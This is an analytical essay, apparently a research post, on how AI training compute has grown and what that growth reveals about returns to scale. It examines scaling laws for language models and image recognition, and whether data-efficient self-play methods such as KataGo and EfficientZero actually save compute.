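OpenAI's total spending on computing has followed something like this slower path. It was about $30 million in 2017, and Quartz (2026) reports Brockman's testimony that the company projects $50 billion for 2026. These figures cover all of the company's computing rather than a single experiment, but they imply growth of about 2.3 times a year, compared with the six to nine times that the trend would have required.

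Progress in AI could likewise continue after spending stops growing, because more efficient algorithms let researchers improve their systems on a fixed budget. *On AI and Compute* predicted that after the trend ended, the cost of a run of a given size would keep halving about every four years, so more companies and governments could afford one, and that further advances would have to come from better algorithms. Carey's cost calculation did not include improvements in algorithms and did not need to, since it gave the price of a fixed number of operations. He also compared the trend with estimates of the computation in a human brain, which bears on what those operations might achieve.

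## Whether fast compute growth means poor returns

While Carey asked how long the growth in compute could last, his colleague Ben Garfinkel asked how much progress it had produced so far. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a December post revised the following February, Garfinkel (2018) pointed out that OpenAI's trend could just as easily mean that extremely capable AI was further away than people had thought, though many readers had taken it as a sign that it was closer. People had already seen how much AI had improved since 2012, so if that improvement had taken far more compute than they realised, each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought.

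### The inference as a ratio

Garfinkel made the argument in words, but it amounts to a division:

return on compute = rate of progress ÷ rate of growth in compute

Suppose the best score on a test rose by 60 points in five years. If compute doubled every two years, it doubled 2.5 times in that period, for an average gain of 24 points per doubling. If it instead doubled every 3.4 months, it doubled 17.6 times, for an average gain of 3.4 points. The faster growth rate makes the estimated return per doubling about a seventh as large, even though the score rose by the same amount.

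The correction doesn't change the forecast of 12 points a year if compute keeps doubling every 3.4 months. But once growth slows to a doubling every two years, the old estimate of the return still implies 12 points a year, while the new one implies 1.7. Garfinkel therefore also relied on Carey's argument that the fast growth would soon become unaffordable. He concluded that progress would probably slow before long, and that people would be underwhelmed by how far AI had come by then.

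He assumed, as OpenAI had, that compute was one of the main causes of progress, but in the example it is the only cause. The more of the progress that came from better algorithms, the lower the return on compute, but the less progress would slow when compute growth did. If algorithms had produced half of the 60 points, the return on compute would be only 1.7 points per doubling. But algorithms would go on adding 6 points a year after compute slowed, so progress would fall only to about 6.9 points a year.

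The size of the correction also depends on OpenAI's doubling time. If compute doubled every six months, as Sevilla and colleagues later estimated, there would be 10 doublings in five years, each adding 6 points, which is still a quarter of what the observer first believed.

### The comparison with drug research

Garfinkel considered the pessimistic reading the default, because people nearly always read such trends that way in other fields. His main example was "Eroom's law" ("Moore" spelled backwards), the observation that drug development has progressed steadily even though research spending has grown exponentially and the technology for finding drugs has become much more powerful. The drug industry treats this as a problem. He also cited "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2018), which is similarly pessimistic about agriculture and semiconductor manufacturing. He thought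 anyone who wanted to treat AI differently needed clear and compelling reasons.

The comparison isn't exact, because drug research spending is measured in dollars and OpenAI's trend is measured in operations, which get cheaper over time. This makes little difference for the years in question, since most of the growth in compute came from using more chips for longer.

Semiconductors give less support to pessimism. Returns on chip research may have been falling, but computing still got steadily cheaper for 25 years, according to AI Impacts' figures. Garfinkel's forecast of a slowdown therefore depends much more on Carey's limit to spending than on the similarity to drug research.

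### Had people underestimated AI's capability?

The author of *On AI and Compute* had first reacted to OpenAI's trend with optimism, and tried to work out where he and Garfinkel disagreed. He wrote the relation as

capability = compute × algorithms

where "algorithms" stands for how effectively a system uses its compute. If compute turns out to be higher than expected, then either capability is higher too or algorithms are worse. Garfinkel took capability as known and lowered his estimate of algorithms. The post's author replied that nobody can observe capability precisely, so there is some room to raise it instead.

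How much room there is depends on whether people know more about what AI systems can do or about how good the algorithms are in this sense. A forecaster equally unsure about both should split the surprise evenly between them (on a logarithmic scale). But in 2018 researchers could watch AI systems play games and label photographs, while they had no independent measure of algorithm quality, so most of the revision should fall on algorithms. The post's author accepted that this was probably the right default.

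His own illustration weakened his argument. He used counts of cortical neurons to put AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, at about the level of a blackbird. A commenter answered that blackbirds are vastly more impressive, because they cope with the real world, which allows far more actions than a board game, and can't play millions of practice rounds first. If AlphaZero had a blackbird's compute but much less than its ability, its algorithms were poor. The author agreed that he would rather have the blackbird, though he thought it fairer to compare training with evolution than with one bird's life.

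The equation itself also has a problem. Compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, so unless algorithms got worse, the equation implies that "capability" rose at least 300,000-fold. Nobody measures ability on such a scale. The product it calls "capability" is really effective compute, and we can't use it to work out how much better a system becomes when its effective compute doubles, which is what Garfinkel was asking.

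### Thresholds based on the brain

Past returns would matter less if some fixed amount of compute were enough for human-level AI. Carey proposed three such amounts. The smallest is the compute needed to simulate a human brain for the 18 years of a childhood. The next extends the simulation to 300 years, to allow for AI systems learning more slowly than people. Carey rounded this figure from the 285 years it would take to play, at an hour a game, the roughly 2.5 million games AlphaGo Zero needed to become superhuman. The largest is the compute needed to simulate the evolution of nervous systems, with 10^25 neurons running for a billion years, which was far out of reach on any estimate.

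To turn years into operations, one needs to know how many operations a second it takes to simulate a brain. The estimates differ enormously:

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | 18 years (FLOP) | 285 years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from machine vision and the retina | 3 × 10^13 | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.7 × 10^23 |
| Kurzweil, from comparisons of several brain functions with software | 10^16 | 5.7 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^25 |
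| Median of those AI Impacts collected, roughly a model of spiking neurons | 10^18 | 5.7 × 10^26 | 9 × 10^27 |
| Simulation of the brain's metabolism | 10^25 | 5.7 × 10^33 | 9 × 10^34 |

AlphaGo Zero, at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, had already passed the 18-year milestone on Moravec's estimate. Carey calculated that, on the median estimate, the 2018 trend would reach that milestone within 3.5 years and the 300-year milestone 14 months later. *On AI and Compute* favored the low estimates because the high ones measure the compute needed to imitate the brain's physical detail rather than the useful computation the brain performs. It used Kurzweil's figure and predicted that a project would reach the 18-year milestone by about March 2024 even if the trend slowed.

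That forecast came true. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the milestone. (Estimates for GPT-4 are rough, but Llama 3.1 405B passed the milestone by a wider margin a year later.) Neither model could learn whatever an 18-year-old can. This doesn't refute Carey, who had said the AI would also need a learning algorithm as efficient as the brain's, similar built-in knowledge and similar data.

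Those conditions are the weak point of the reply to Garfinkel. If returns on compute are poor because the algorithms are poor, an AI with a brain's worth of compute won't perform like a brain. Garfinkel had anticipated the argument in a footnote, where he said its proponents would have to estimate the minimum compute independently of current returns, show that this much will be available before growth stops, and show that having it is nearly enough. He thought it very hard to make all three steps convincing. Even if they succeed, he added, OpenAI's trend mostly changes when AI might reach the threshold, for example in five years instead of ten. The trend does little to show that the threshold is the right one.

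Carey wasn't sure about the 300-year milestone either. It might be too low, because general intelligence ought to take more examples to learn than Go does. It might also be too high, because AlphaGo Zero started from nothing, while the original AlphaGo learned partly from human games and needed about a tenth as many examples. Carey also suggested a test that doesn't involve comparison with the brain. Anyone who thinks human-level AI is further from AlphaGo Zero than AlphaGo Zero was from AlexNet should expect it to take more than six years. Like Garfinkel's argument, this one extrapolates from observed progress.

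### Whose forecasts should change

In the comments on *On AI and Compute*, a reader who forecasts by extrapolating progress considered people who judge how far AI has come, how fast it is moving and how far it has to go. If they did this without knowing how quickly compute was growing, the reader argued, they should now expect human-level AI later than before. This doesn't apply to people who forecast from compute alone, because faster growth brings any given compute threshold closer.

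The post's author accepted that this would hold if researchers had agreed on a measure of progress towards human-level AI and had known its rate of change before OpenAI published, but he doubted that anyone could construct such a measure. The commenter meant something looser, a set of impressions that works as a weak forecast. Researchers' impressions also depend on the methods behind a result. For example, many were unimpressed by the nominally impressive score of Uber's Go-Explore on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, because of the assumptions built into its algorithm.

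This limits Garfinkel's inference without refuting it, since many forecasts do rest on impressions of recent progress. Garfinkel himself noted another limit, that OpenAI's trend describes only the best-resourced projects. If progress depends more on the compute that a typical talented researcher has, the growth in those projects' compute is a poor measure of the input, and the calculated return means little.

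### Measured returns for language models

Garfinkel had no measurements of the return on compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured it for one kind of model in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text and recorded the loss, the standard measure of error in predicting text. The loss for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10 per cent gives a loss of 2.3, and a probability of 100 per cent gives a loss of zero.

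When developers divide compute well between model size and data, the average loss follows a power law:

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 ÷ C)^0.05

Here C is training compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05 = 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent, and one doubling lowers the loss by 3.4 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. This figure is sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues also derived the exponent from their other fits and got 0.054, which they considered excellent agreement, but with that exponent, halving the loss takes only about 375,000 times the compute.

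They wrote that a power law of this kind means diminishing returns. They also knew that theirs couldn't continue forever, because nobody can perfectly predict text in which many words could equally well have been different. They estimated that the formula would break down by about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, at a loss near 1.7, though the compute could be ten times more or less. Between their smallest and largest compute budgets, the loss roughly halved, from about 6 to 3. Halving it again, to 1.5, would take it below their estimate of the floor, so by that estimate no amount of compute would be enough.

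### Subtracting the part that can't be removed

It makes more sense to measure how much of the removable loss is left. Hoffmann and colleagues did this at DeepMind in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the reducible loss, which comes from the model being too small and from it having seen too little text.

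A developer with a fixed budget must choose N and D so that 6 × N × D = C. The best choice is the point where a 1 per cent increase in N helps exactly as much as the matching decrease in D hurts, so that

α × A ÷ N^α = β × B ÷ D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as the budget grows, and both shrink as some power C^−γ. That requires N to grow as C^(γ/α) and D as C^(γ/β). Since N × D must grow in step with C, the two exponents add up to 1, which gives

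γ = αβ ÷ (α + β)

The paper's rounded constants, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, give γ = 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or about 91, times the compute. With the more precise constants in the paper's source files, 0.3392 and 0.2849, it takes 88 times the compute.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that these constants were wrong. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, and the original formula fitted them badly. Part of the misfit came from rounding β to 0.28, which inflates the last term by 13 per cent for a typical dataset. The rest came from the fitting software, which stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors when they should have summed them. One of the lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explains some error bars so narrow that they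 would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The corrected exponents are 0.3478 and 0.3658, so γ = 0.178 and a halving takes about 49 times the compute. If the errors in the two exponents are independent, one standard error either way gives a range of 42 to 57. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit to 54 runs on a different dataset, with both exponents equal to 0.353, which implies 51 times the compute. The published 90-fold figure is therefore probably too high, and 50-fold is a better estimate.

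The change from a million to 50 comes mostly from measuring a smaller quantity rather than from better returns to scaling. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their results by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Fifty times the compute would halve the reducible part, which would lower the total loss by 4 per cent. Kaplan's power law predicts an 18 per cent reduction for the same increase in compute. The size of the reducible loss is uncertain because nobody can observe E directly, and the original constants put it at 0.23 for Chinchilla.

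Returns also depend on how well a developer spends the compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into larger models. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), this advice led to models such as GPT-3. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that parameters and data should grow about equally. Their model Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher scored 60.0.

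### Image recognition and other tasks

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) looked at test results instead of loss. They used 1,058 research papers and other benchmark sources to compare the error rates of published systems with the compute used to train them.

They began with a theoretical best case. Statistical error falls no faster than one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data. In deep learning, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the data, and training compute is proportional to the product of the two. Four times the data therefore takes 16 times the compute. If performance is defined as 1 divided by the error, compute grows as at least the fourth power of performance.

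On ImageNet, the standard test of image classification, compute grew as about the ninth power of (1/error rate), so halving the error rate would take about 2^9 = 512 times the compute. The confidence interval for the exponent runs from 7 to 13.9, which means 128 to about 15,000 times the compute. When Thompson and colleagues measured compute by the hardware's capacity and running time, the exponent was about 14 for ImageNet, 7.7 for answering questions, and around 50 for detecting objects, recognising names and translating.

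These measurements aren't directly comparable, because each halves something different:

| Source | What is halved | Compute required |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss on text | about 1,000,000× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, precise constants | Reducible loss on text | 88× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible loss on text | 49× |
| Thompson and colleagues | Error rate on ImageNet | 512× |

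Thompson and colleagues extrapolated from their results that reducing the ImageNet error rate from 11.5 to 5 per cent would take 100,000 times the compute and cost about $100 billion. They didn't expect anyone to pay this, and concluded that deep learning would have to become far more efficient or stop improving on such tests.

The $100 billion figure, however, depends heavily on the measure of compute and the assumed relation between compute and performance. It reflects a 100,000-fold increase in compute, which corresponds to the exponent of 14. With the exponent of 9 from their more precise measure of compute, the same improvement takes about 1,800 times as much compute, which would cut the cost to roughly $2 billion. When they replaced the power law with an exponential relation that fitted the data about equally well, the cost rose to $10^19.

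A comparison of published systems also can't isolate the effect of compute. Compute explained 43 per cent of the variation in ImageNet performance. Adding a time trend explained another 12 per cent, and suggested that three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute. The fits are good evidence that returns were low with the methods of the time, but much weaker evidence of what a given improvement will cost later.

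### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote *The Scaling Paradox* to explain how the same scaling laws could impress the heads of AI companies and look terrible on paper. He defined accuracy as 1 divided by the loss and calculated from Kaplan's exponent that the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Methods that computer scientists consider practical seldom involve powers above 3. He saw the same pattern in OpenAI's models. GPT-3 was visibly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 than GPT-3, but each used about 70 times as much compute as the one before. In most activities, people would expect such an increase in resources to bring a visible improvement.

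Ord argued that better algorithms don't change this. By the estimates he used, they cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 3 each year. That lowers the constant that multiplies the formula but doesn't change the exponent, and computer scientists don't count a lower constant as real progress on a problem that scales badly.

That convention suits problems that can grow without limit, where any fixed saving eventually becomes irrelevant. Here the range is limited, since loss can't fall below its floor, and the constant falls every year. A threefold saving each year compounds to a millionfold saving in under 13 years. If compute also grows 4× a year, as Ord assumed, the combined gain reaches a millionfold in less than six years.

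Ord concluded that progress per year had been impressive even though progress per operation had not. He thought AI had seemed to improve even faster since 2020 than in the five years before. This fits poorly with Garfinkel's forecast, because compute was growing more slowly than in the trend he had started from. But Garfinkel had made an exception for major changes to the status quo, and the move to large language models was arguably such a change.

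David Manheim, in *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, asked what better scaling would look like and suspected that better scaling was impossible. Some of the text that models learn from is random, such as typing errors or published tables of random digits. Other text is easy to write but hard to predict. Someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by its factors, but a model that sees only the product has to factorise it to predict what comes next. Essays and programs can be hard to predict in the same way because people often write the beginning last.

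Manheim's examples explain why the last part of the loss takes so much compute to remove. They don't show that the exponents must be as small as researchers have measured, because most text is neither random nor a list of factorised numbers. Ord cited the human mind as evidence that better ways of learning exist, because it becomes generally intelligent without reading the whole internet. The human example shows that general intelligence can take less data. But people don't learn by minimising loss on internet text, so it doesn't show whether the loss itself could fall faster.

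### What a small fall in loss is worth

Loss matters to developers only because it tends to fall as models become more useful. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss could hide what look like qualitative changes in ability, much as smooth economic growth gives no hint of the particular inventions behind it. Chinchilla illustrates this on a small scale. On a test of predicting Wikipedia text, its loss was about 4 per cent lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, its error rate was 32.4 per cent against 40.0, which is 19 per cent lower. (Chinchilla had seen more text, which may have included some of the test material, and Hoffmann and colleagues trusted MMLU more for that reason.)

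Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed how small improvements can add up in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is p^n. The longest task that it completes half the time is therefore

n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent would look negligible on a test of single steps. But if errors are independent, it raises the length of task the model can complete without error half the time from 69 steps to 693.

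They tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common words, each with a number. On each turn, it gets a word from the list and has to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment, with 32 billion parameters, was right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the gains didn't seem to shrink with size, although each family had at most four sizes to compare.

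The formula did not account for accuracy per step falling as the task went on. This happened partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had this problem too, but models that reasoned in writing before answering did not.

Measuring progress by task length doesn't eliminate diminishing returns, however. If the error per step falls in proportion to the reducible loss, which is only a guess, the corrected constants imply that each doubling of compute would make the longest task about 13 per cent longer. Each doubling would then add more steps than the last, so the curve would bend upwards on a chart with compute on a logarithmic scale. But task length would still grow far more slowly than compute, and the gain per operation would keep falling. Calling diminishing returns an "illusion" is therefore accurate only if compute is counted in doublings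 rather than operations.

More direct measurements of ability show a similar pattern. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that larger reasoning models solve harder problems, but that capability grows less than proportionally with the number of parameters. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that if reducible loss shrinks towards zero for everyone, the leader's advantage in loss must shrink too, since it can never be larger than the reducible loss of the model behind. They expect even companies that expand their compute exponentially faster than others to end up with little advantage in capability. Their conclusion depends on loss differences reflecting the abilities people care about, and they give benchmark evidence for this. But if small differences in loss decide whether a model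 can finish a long task, the leader could keep a valuable advantage for much longer.

A larger training run pays for a company if the extra value exceeds the extra cost. Suppose the value of a model's work rises by 13 per cent with each doubling, as task length does. Doubling a $50 million run then pays if the model's work was already worth about $400 million, while doubling a $5 billion run requires work worth nearly $40 billion. Companies can therefore profit from larger runs despite falling returns if the value of what AI already does grows fast enough, and Ord accepted that it might. He thought the potential benefits, which include replacing much of human labour, could justify enormous costs.

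As evidence that value keeps pace with compute, OpenAI has offered figures showing its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. It explains that more compute makes better models, which bring in the revenue to buy more compute. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord accepted the figures but doubted the explanation, because it would mean that revenue rises in exact proportion to compute despite changes in technology, competition and customers, even though loss falls only as the 0.05th power of compute. He thought it more likely that revenue determines how much compute OpenAI can afford, and didn't believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue.

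## Self-play, where compute produces the data

The returns measured so far come from models that learned from text and photographs. In self-play, a program computes its own examples by playing against itself, so a method that needs fewer games can save compute as well as data. As methods become more data-efficient, they might therefore offset the growth in compute.

### Playing and learning

The training compute of such a run has two parts:

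training compute = games × moves per game × cost of choosing a move + cost of learning updates

With a fixed dataset, the first part is zero. In self-play, a method that needs k times fewer games cuts the first part k-fold. If the developer also makes k times fewer updates, the whole total falls k-fold. But if the system makes as many updates as before, by going over each game more often, only the first part shrinks:

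saving in compute = 1 ÷ (g ÷ k + 1 − g)

Here g is the share of the original compute that went into playing. Suppose playing took 90 per cent, learning took the other 10, and a better method needs a tenth of the games. Playing now takes 9 per cent of the original compute and learning still takes 10, for a total of 19 per cent, so a tenfold gain in data efficiency cuts compute only about fivefold. Even with far fewer games, the reduction would stay below tenfold, because learning takes as much compute as before.

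### AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run

AlphaGo Zero, the top point of the 2018 trend, used nearly all its training compute to play against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the method in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program then runs 1,600 search simulations per move. Each simulation follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search hasn't examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the result updates the average value of the moves that led there. The program chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one. Training then moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate of the winner closer to the game's actual result.

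The search is expensive, but it gives the network better play than its own to imitate. In a tournament with five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185 with search, while the network alone reached 3,055. (A lead of 200 points on this scale means a 75 per cent chance of winning.)

Nearly all the work of evaluating a position takes place in 78 similar layers. At each of the board's 361 points, a layer computes 256 numbers, each from a 3 × 3 patch of points with 256 numbers per point. Counting a multiplication and an addition for each input gives

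78 × 361 × 256 × (9 × 256) × 2 ≈ 3.3 × 10^10 FLOP per evaluation

The 40-day run played 29 million games. DeepMind didn't publish their average length, only a maximum of 722 moves, so the calculation assumes 200:

playing: 29 × 10^6 games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations × 3.3 × 10^10 ≈ 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The network learned from 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions. As in OpenAI's estimates, learning from a position costs three times as much as evaluating it:

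learning: 3.1 × 10^6 batches × 2,048 positions × 3 × 3.3 × 10^10 ≈ 6 × 10^20 FLOP

Playing therefore took almost 500 times as much compute as learning, or 99.8 per cent of the total. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the network, which appears in both lines. Choosing each move took 1,600 evaluations. The network then learned from the move 1.1 times on average, which took as much compute as about 3.3 evaluations. If the average game lasted only 100 moves, playing would still account for more than 99 per cent of the compute.

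The total is about twice the 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, that Carey gives for AlphaGo Zero. Part of the gap may come from shortcuts that the calculation ignores. The program resigned clearly lost games, kept the relevant part of its search from one move to the next, and recognised positions it had already evaluated. The calculation also leaves out the test matches, which would raise the total. After every 1,000 batches, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far, and it took over the self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent of them. These matches add about 1.2 million games, which is only 4 per cent more playing, but they used about 20 times as much compute as all the learning.

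Epoch AI also concludes that generating games took most of the training compute for AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master. It leaves both out of its preferred trend for frontier models.

AlphaGo Zero used so little of its compute for learning that needing fewer games would have reduced its total compute almost proportionally. A method that needed a tenth as many games, with the same number of updates, would have cut the total by a factor of 9.8.

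### AlphaZero and the OpenAI Five rerun

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much less compute newer methods need to match an old result. In image recognition, the most efficient of the newer classifiers they trained, EfficientNet-b0 from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same accuracy on ImageNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months. EfficientNet-b0 made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per image. The result depends somewhat on when training stops. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

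Hernandez and Brown also estimated gains for two game-playing systems. One was AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, which learned chess and shogi as well as Go. AlphaZero's full run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 ÷ 390,000 ≈ 8

This eightfold gain seems to combine two versions of AlphaGo Zero. The compute figure appears to belong to the version that trained for 40 days, but *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) compared AlphaZero with a version that had trained for three days with a network half as deep. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against it. By the same count as before, the three-day run of 4.9 million games took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. An eighth of Carey's figure for the 40-day version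 is 2 × 10^22. So AlphaZero may have needed about as much compute to match the three-day version as that version had used. Unless Hernandez and Brown had a comparison with the 40-day version, the real reduction in compute for Go was probably far below eightfold.

AlphaZero's developers weren't mainly trying to save data. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each position into eight. AlphaZero gave this up because chess and shogi lack the symmetry. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it interesting that AlphaZero still came out slightly ahead of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to learn from them, which shows how much of the work was still in playing.

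The other system was OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it was trained over ten months with 770 petaflop/s-days of compute. It beat the world champions in April 2019. The team then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the code. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth as much, and won over 98 per cent of its games against the original. It must therefore have matched the original's strength with less than a fifth of the compute.

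Only part of this saving came from better learning. During the first run, the game's publisher kept changing the rules, and the researchers modified the system more than twenty times without starting over. OpenAI Five therefore used part of its compute to learn versions of the game that were later replaced. Hernandez and Brown couldn't say how large that part was. The researchers also needed the first run to develop the code that let Rerun use less compute, so the saving was available only to someone who had already done the larger run or could copy its result.

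### KataGo

The Go program KataGo offers better evidence, because its developer compared it with a system that used the same type of chip. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) set out to reduce the compute that AlphaZero's method requires. His benchmark was ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, which had trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo overtook it after 19 days on about 27 processors, or 1.4 processor-years, which is about 50 times less compute. In a match with equal amounts of search, KataGo won 239 of 400 games.

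Some of the saving came from using less compute to choose each move. KataGo started with a small network, whose evaluations took about 1/24 as much compute as those of the final one, and moved to the full size only after seven and a half days. It also searched thoroughly on just a quarter of its turns. Early in training, a thorough search used 600 simulations and a quick one used 100, so the average was 225. Compared with 600 simulations on every turn, this gives 2.7 times as many games for the same compute. KataGo learned only from the thoroughly searched turns, so it had about a third fewer positions to learn from. But it had more game results, which were scarcer than positions because each game produces only one.

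KataGo also learned more from each game. Knowing only who won doesn't show which part of the board decided the game. KataGo's network was trained to predict the winner, the final score, and who would own each point of the board at the end, so its errors showed where it had misjudged the position.

To measure how much each improvement contributed, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one improvement missing at a time. Removing any one of the six he tested made training take between 1.25 and 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. If the six factors multiply, they explain a 9.1-fold saving. Two of them relied on knowledge of Go, and the other four account for only 3.6-fold. Wu thought that the improvements probably mattered more in longer runs, and that differences in engineering explained some of the rest. His tests didn't measure the effect of starting with smaller networks.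 The total saving of 50-fold is therefore well supported, but it's unclear how much of it would carry over to other tasks, or how much is data efficiency in the strict sense.

### EfficientZero

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) focused only on data. Its system, EfficientZero, learned each of 26 Atari video games from 100,000 moves, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores zero and a human tester scores 100 per cent, EfficientZero's median score was 109 per cent and its mean was 194 per cent. It beat the human on 14 of the 26 games. DQN, DeepMind's earlier Atari program, had reached a median of 96 per cent and a mean of 220 per cent with 500 times as much play.

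EfficientZero builds on DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict how a game will develop without being given the rules. MuZero learns from rewards and search results, which provide little information at each step. Ye and colleagues also trained the network to compare its internal prediction of the next screen with what it computes from the actual screen, so that every move yields hundreds of numbers to learn from. Without this change, the mean score fell from 194 to 88 per cent. A second change let the system predict the total reward over several steps without having to get the timing right, and a third corrected its evaluations of old moves as its play improved. Removing either of these lowered the mean to about 148 per cent.

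Using less data matters most where a computer can't easily generate more. Ye and colleagues point out that a professional who played five games a day would need 11,500 years to play the 21 million games that AlphaZero played. That much practice is feasible in a simulation but not for a robot that has to learn in the real world.

The 500-fold figure also applies to only one point on the learning curve. Ye and colleagues found that their correction for old moves was unnecessary when data was plentiful. *EfficientZero V2* (2024), which extends the method to continuous control, reports that its lead over other systems shrinks as they all get more data. A large developer that can generate billions of moves should therefore expect a much smaller saving.

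### When data efficiency saves compute

These systems divided their compute very differently. The following table counts network evaluations and treats each use of a move in learning as three evaluations. EfficientZero's learning includes the new searches it runs on old positions.

| System | Evaluations to choose a move | Times it learns from each move | Share of compute spent on playing |
|---|---|---|---|
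| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1,600 | 1.1 | 99.8% |
| OpenAI Five | 1 | about 1 | about 25% |
| EfficientZero | 50 | about 300 | about 0.3% |

OpenAI Five didn't search, so learning from a move took more compute than choosing it. (The table leaves out the ordinary processors that ran the game.) If each system needed only a tenth of the moves but as many updates as before, AlphaGo Zero's compute would fall 9.8-fold, OpenAI Five's 1.3-fold, and EfficientZero's hardly at all. Data efficiency thus saves the most compute when playing uses most of it, as it did in AlphaGo Zero, the run at the top of OpenAI's chart. With KataGo's 50-fold saving, AlphaGo Zero would have used about 37 petaflop/s-days, less than the 79 used by Google's translation system.

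Even with a fixed dataset, a data-efficient method can also fail to save compute if it needs more operations per example. In Hernandez and Brown's ImageNet tests, the classifier VGG-11 matched AlexNet after 12 passes through the images instead of 90. But each image took about ten times as many operations, so VGG-11 needed 38 per cent more compute in total.

EfficientZero is a more extreme case. It trained for 120,000 steps on batches of 256 examples, or about 31 million examples drawn from 100,000 moves. For 99 per cent of the examples, it repeated the search with a recent version of the network, using 50 simulations each time. These repeated searches took at least 1.5 billion simulations, about 300 times as many as it had used to play. DQN made 50 million moves and needed one evaluation to choose each, so EfficientZero's repeated searches alone took 30 times as many evaluations as all of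 DQN's play. DQN also learned from its stored moves more than once, which narrows the gap in total compute. Even so, most of EfficientZero's 500-fold saving in data evidently did not become a saving in compute.

Reusing data doesn't always work, either. Berner and colleagues found that learning from the same Dota data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and that eight times could prevent the system from learning to play competently at all. If using each move twice halves the speed, the system needs twice as many updates. Each move supplies two of them, so the system still has to play as many moves as before, and the compute per move rises from 1 + 3 = 4 evaluations to 1 + 6 = 7, or 75 per cent more. Berner and colleagues tested reuse only in early training, at an eighth of Rerun's scale. EfficientZero could reuse its data far more often, but this required extra compute for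 the repeated searches.

### What developers do with the saving

More efficient training reduces total compute only if the developer stops at the old goal, and KataGo's developers kept going. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo needed 513 processor-days to beat ELF OpenGo, but its later, stronger networks had trained for over 15,000, about 29 times as much. ELF had used roughly 27,000, about 50 times KataGo's original 513, so making KataGo stronger took up more than half of the compute originally saved.

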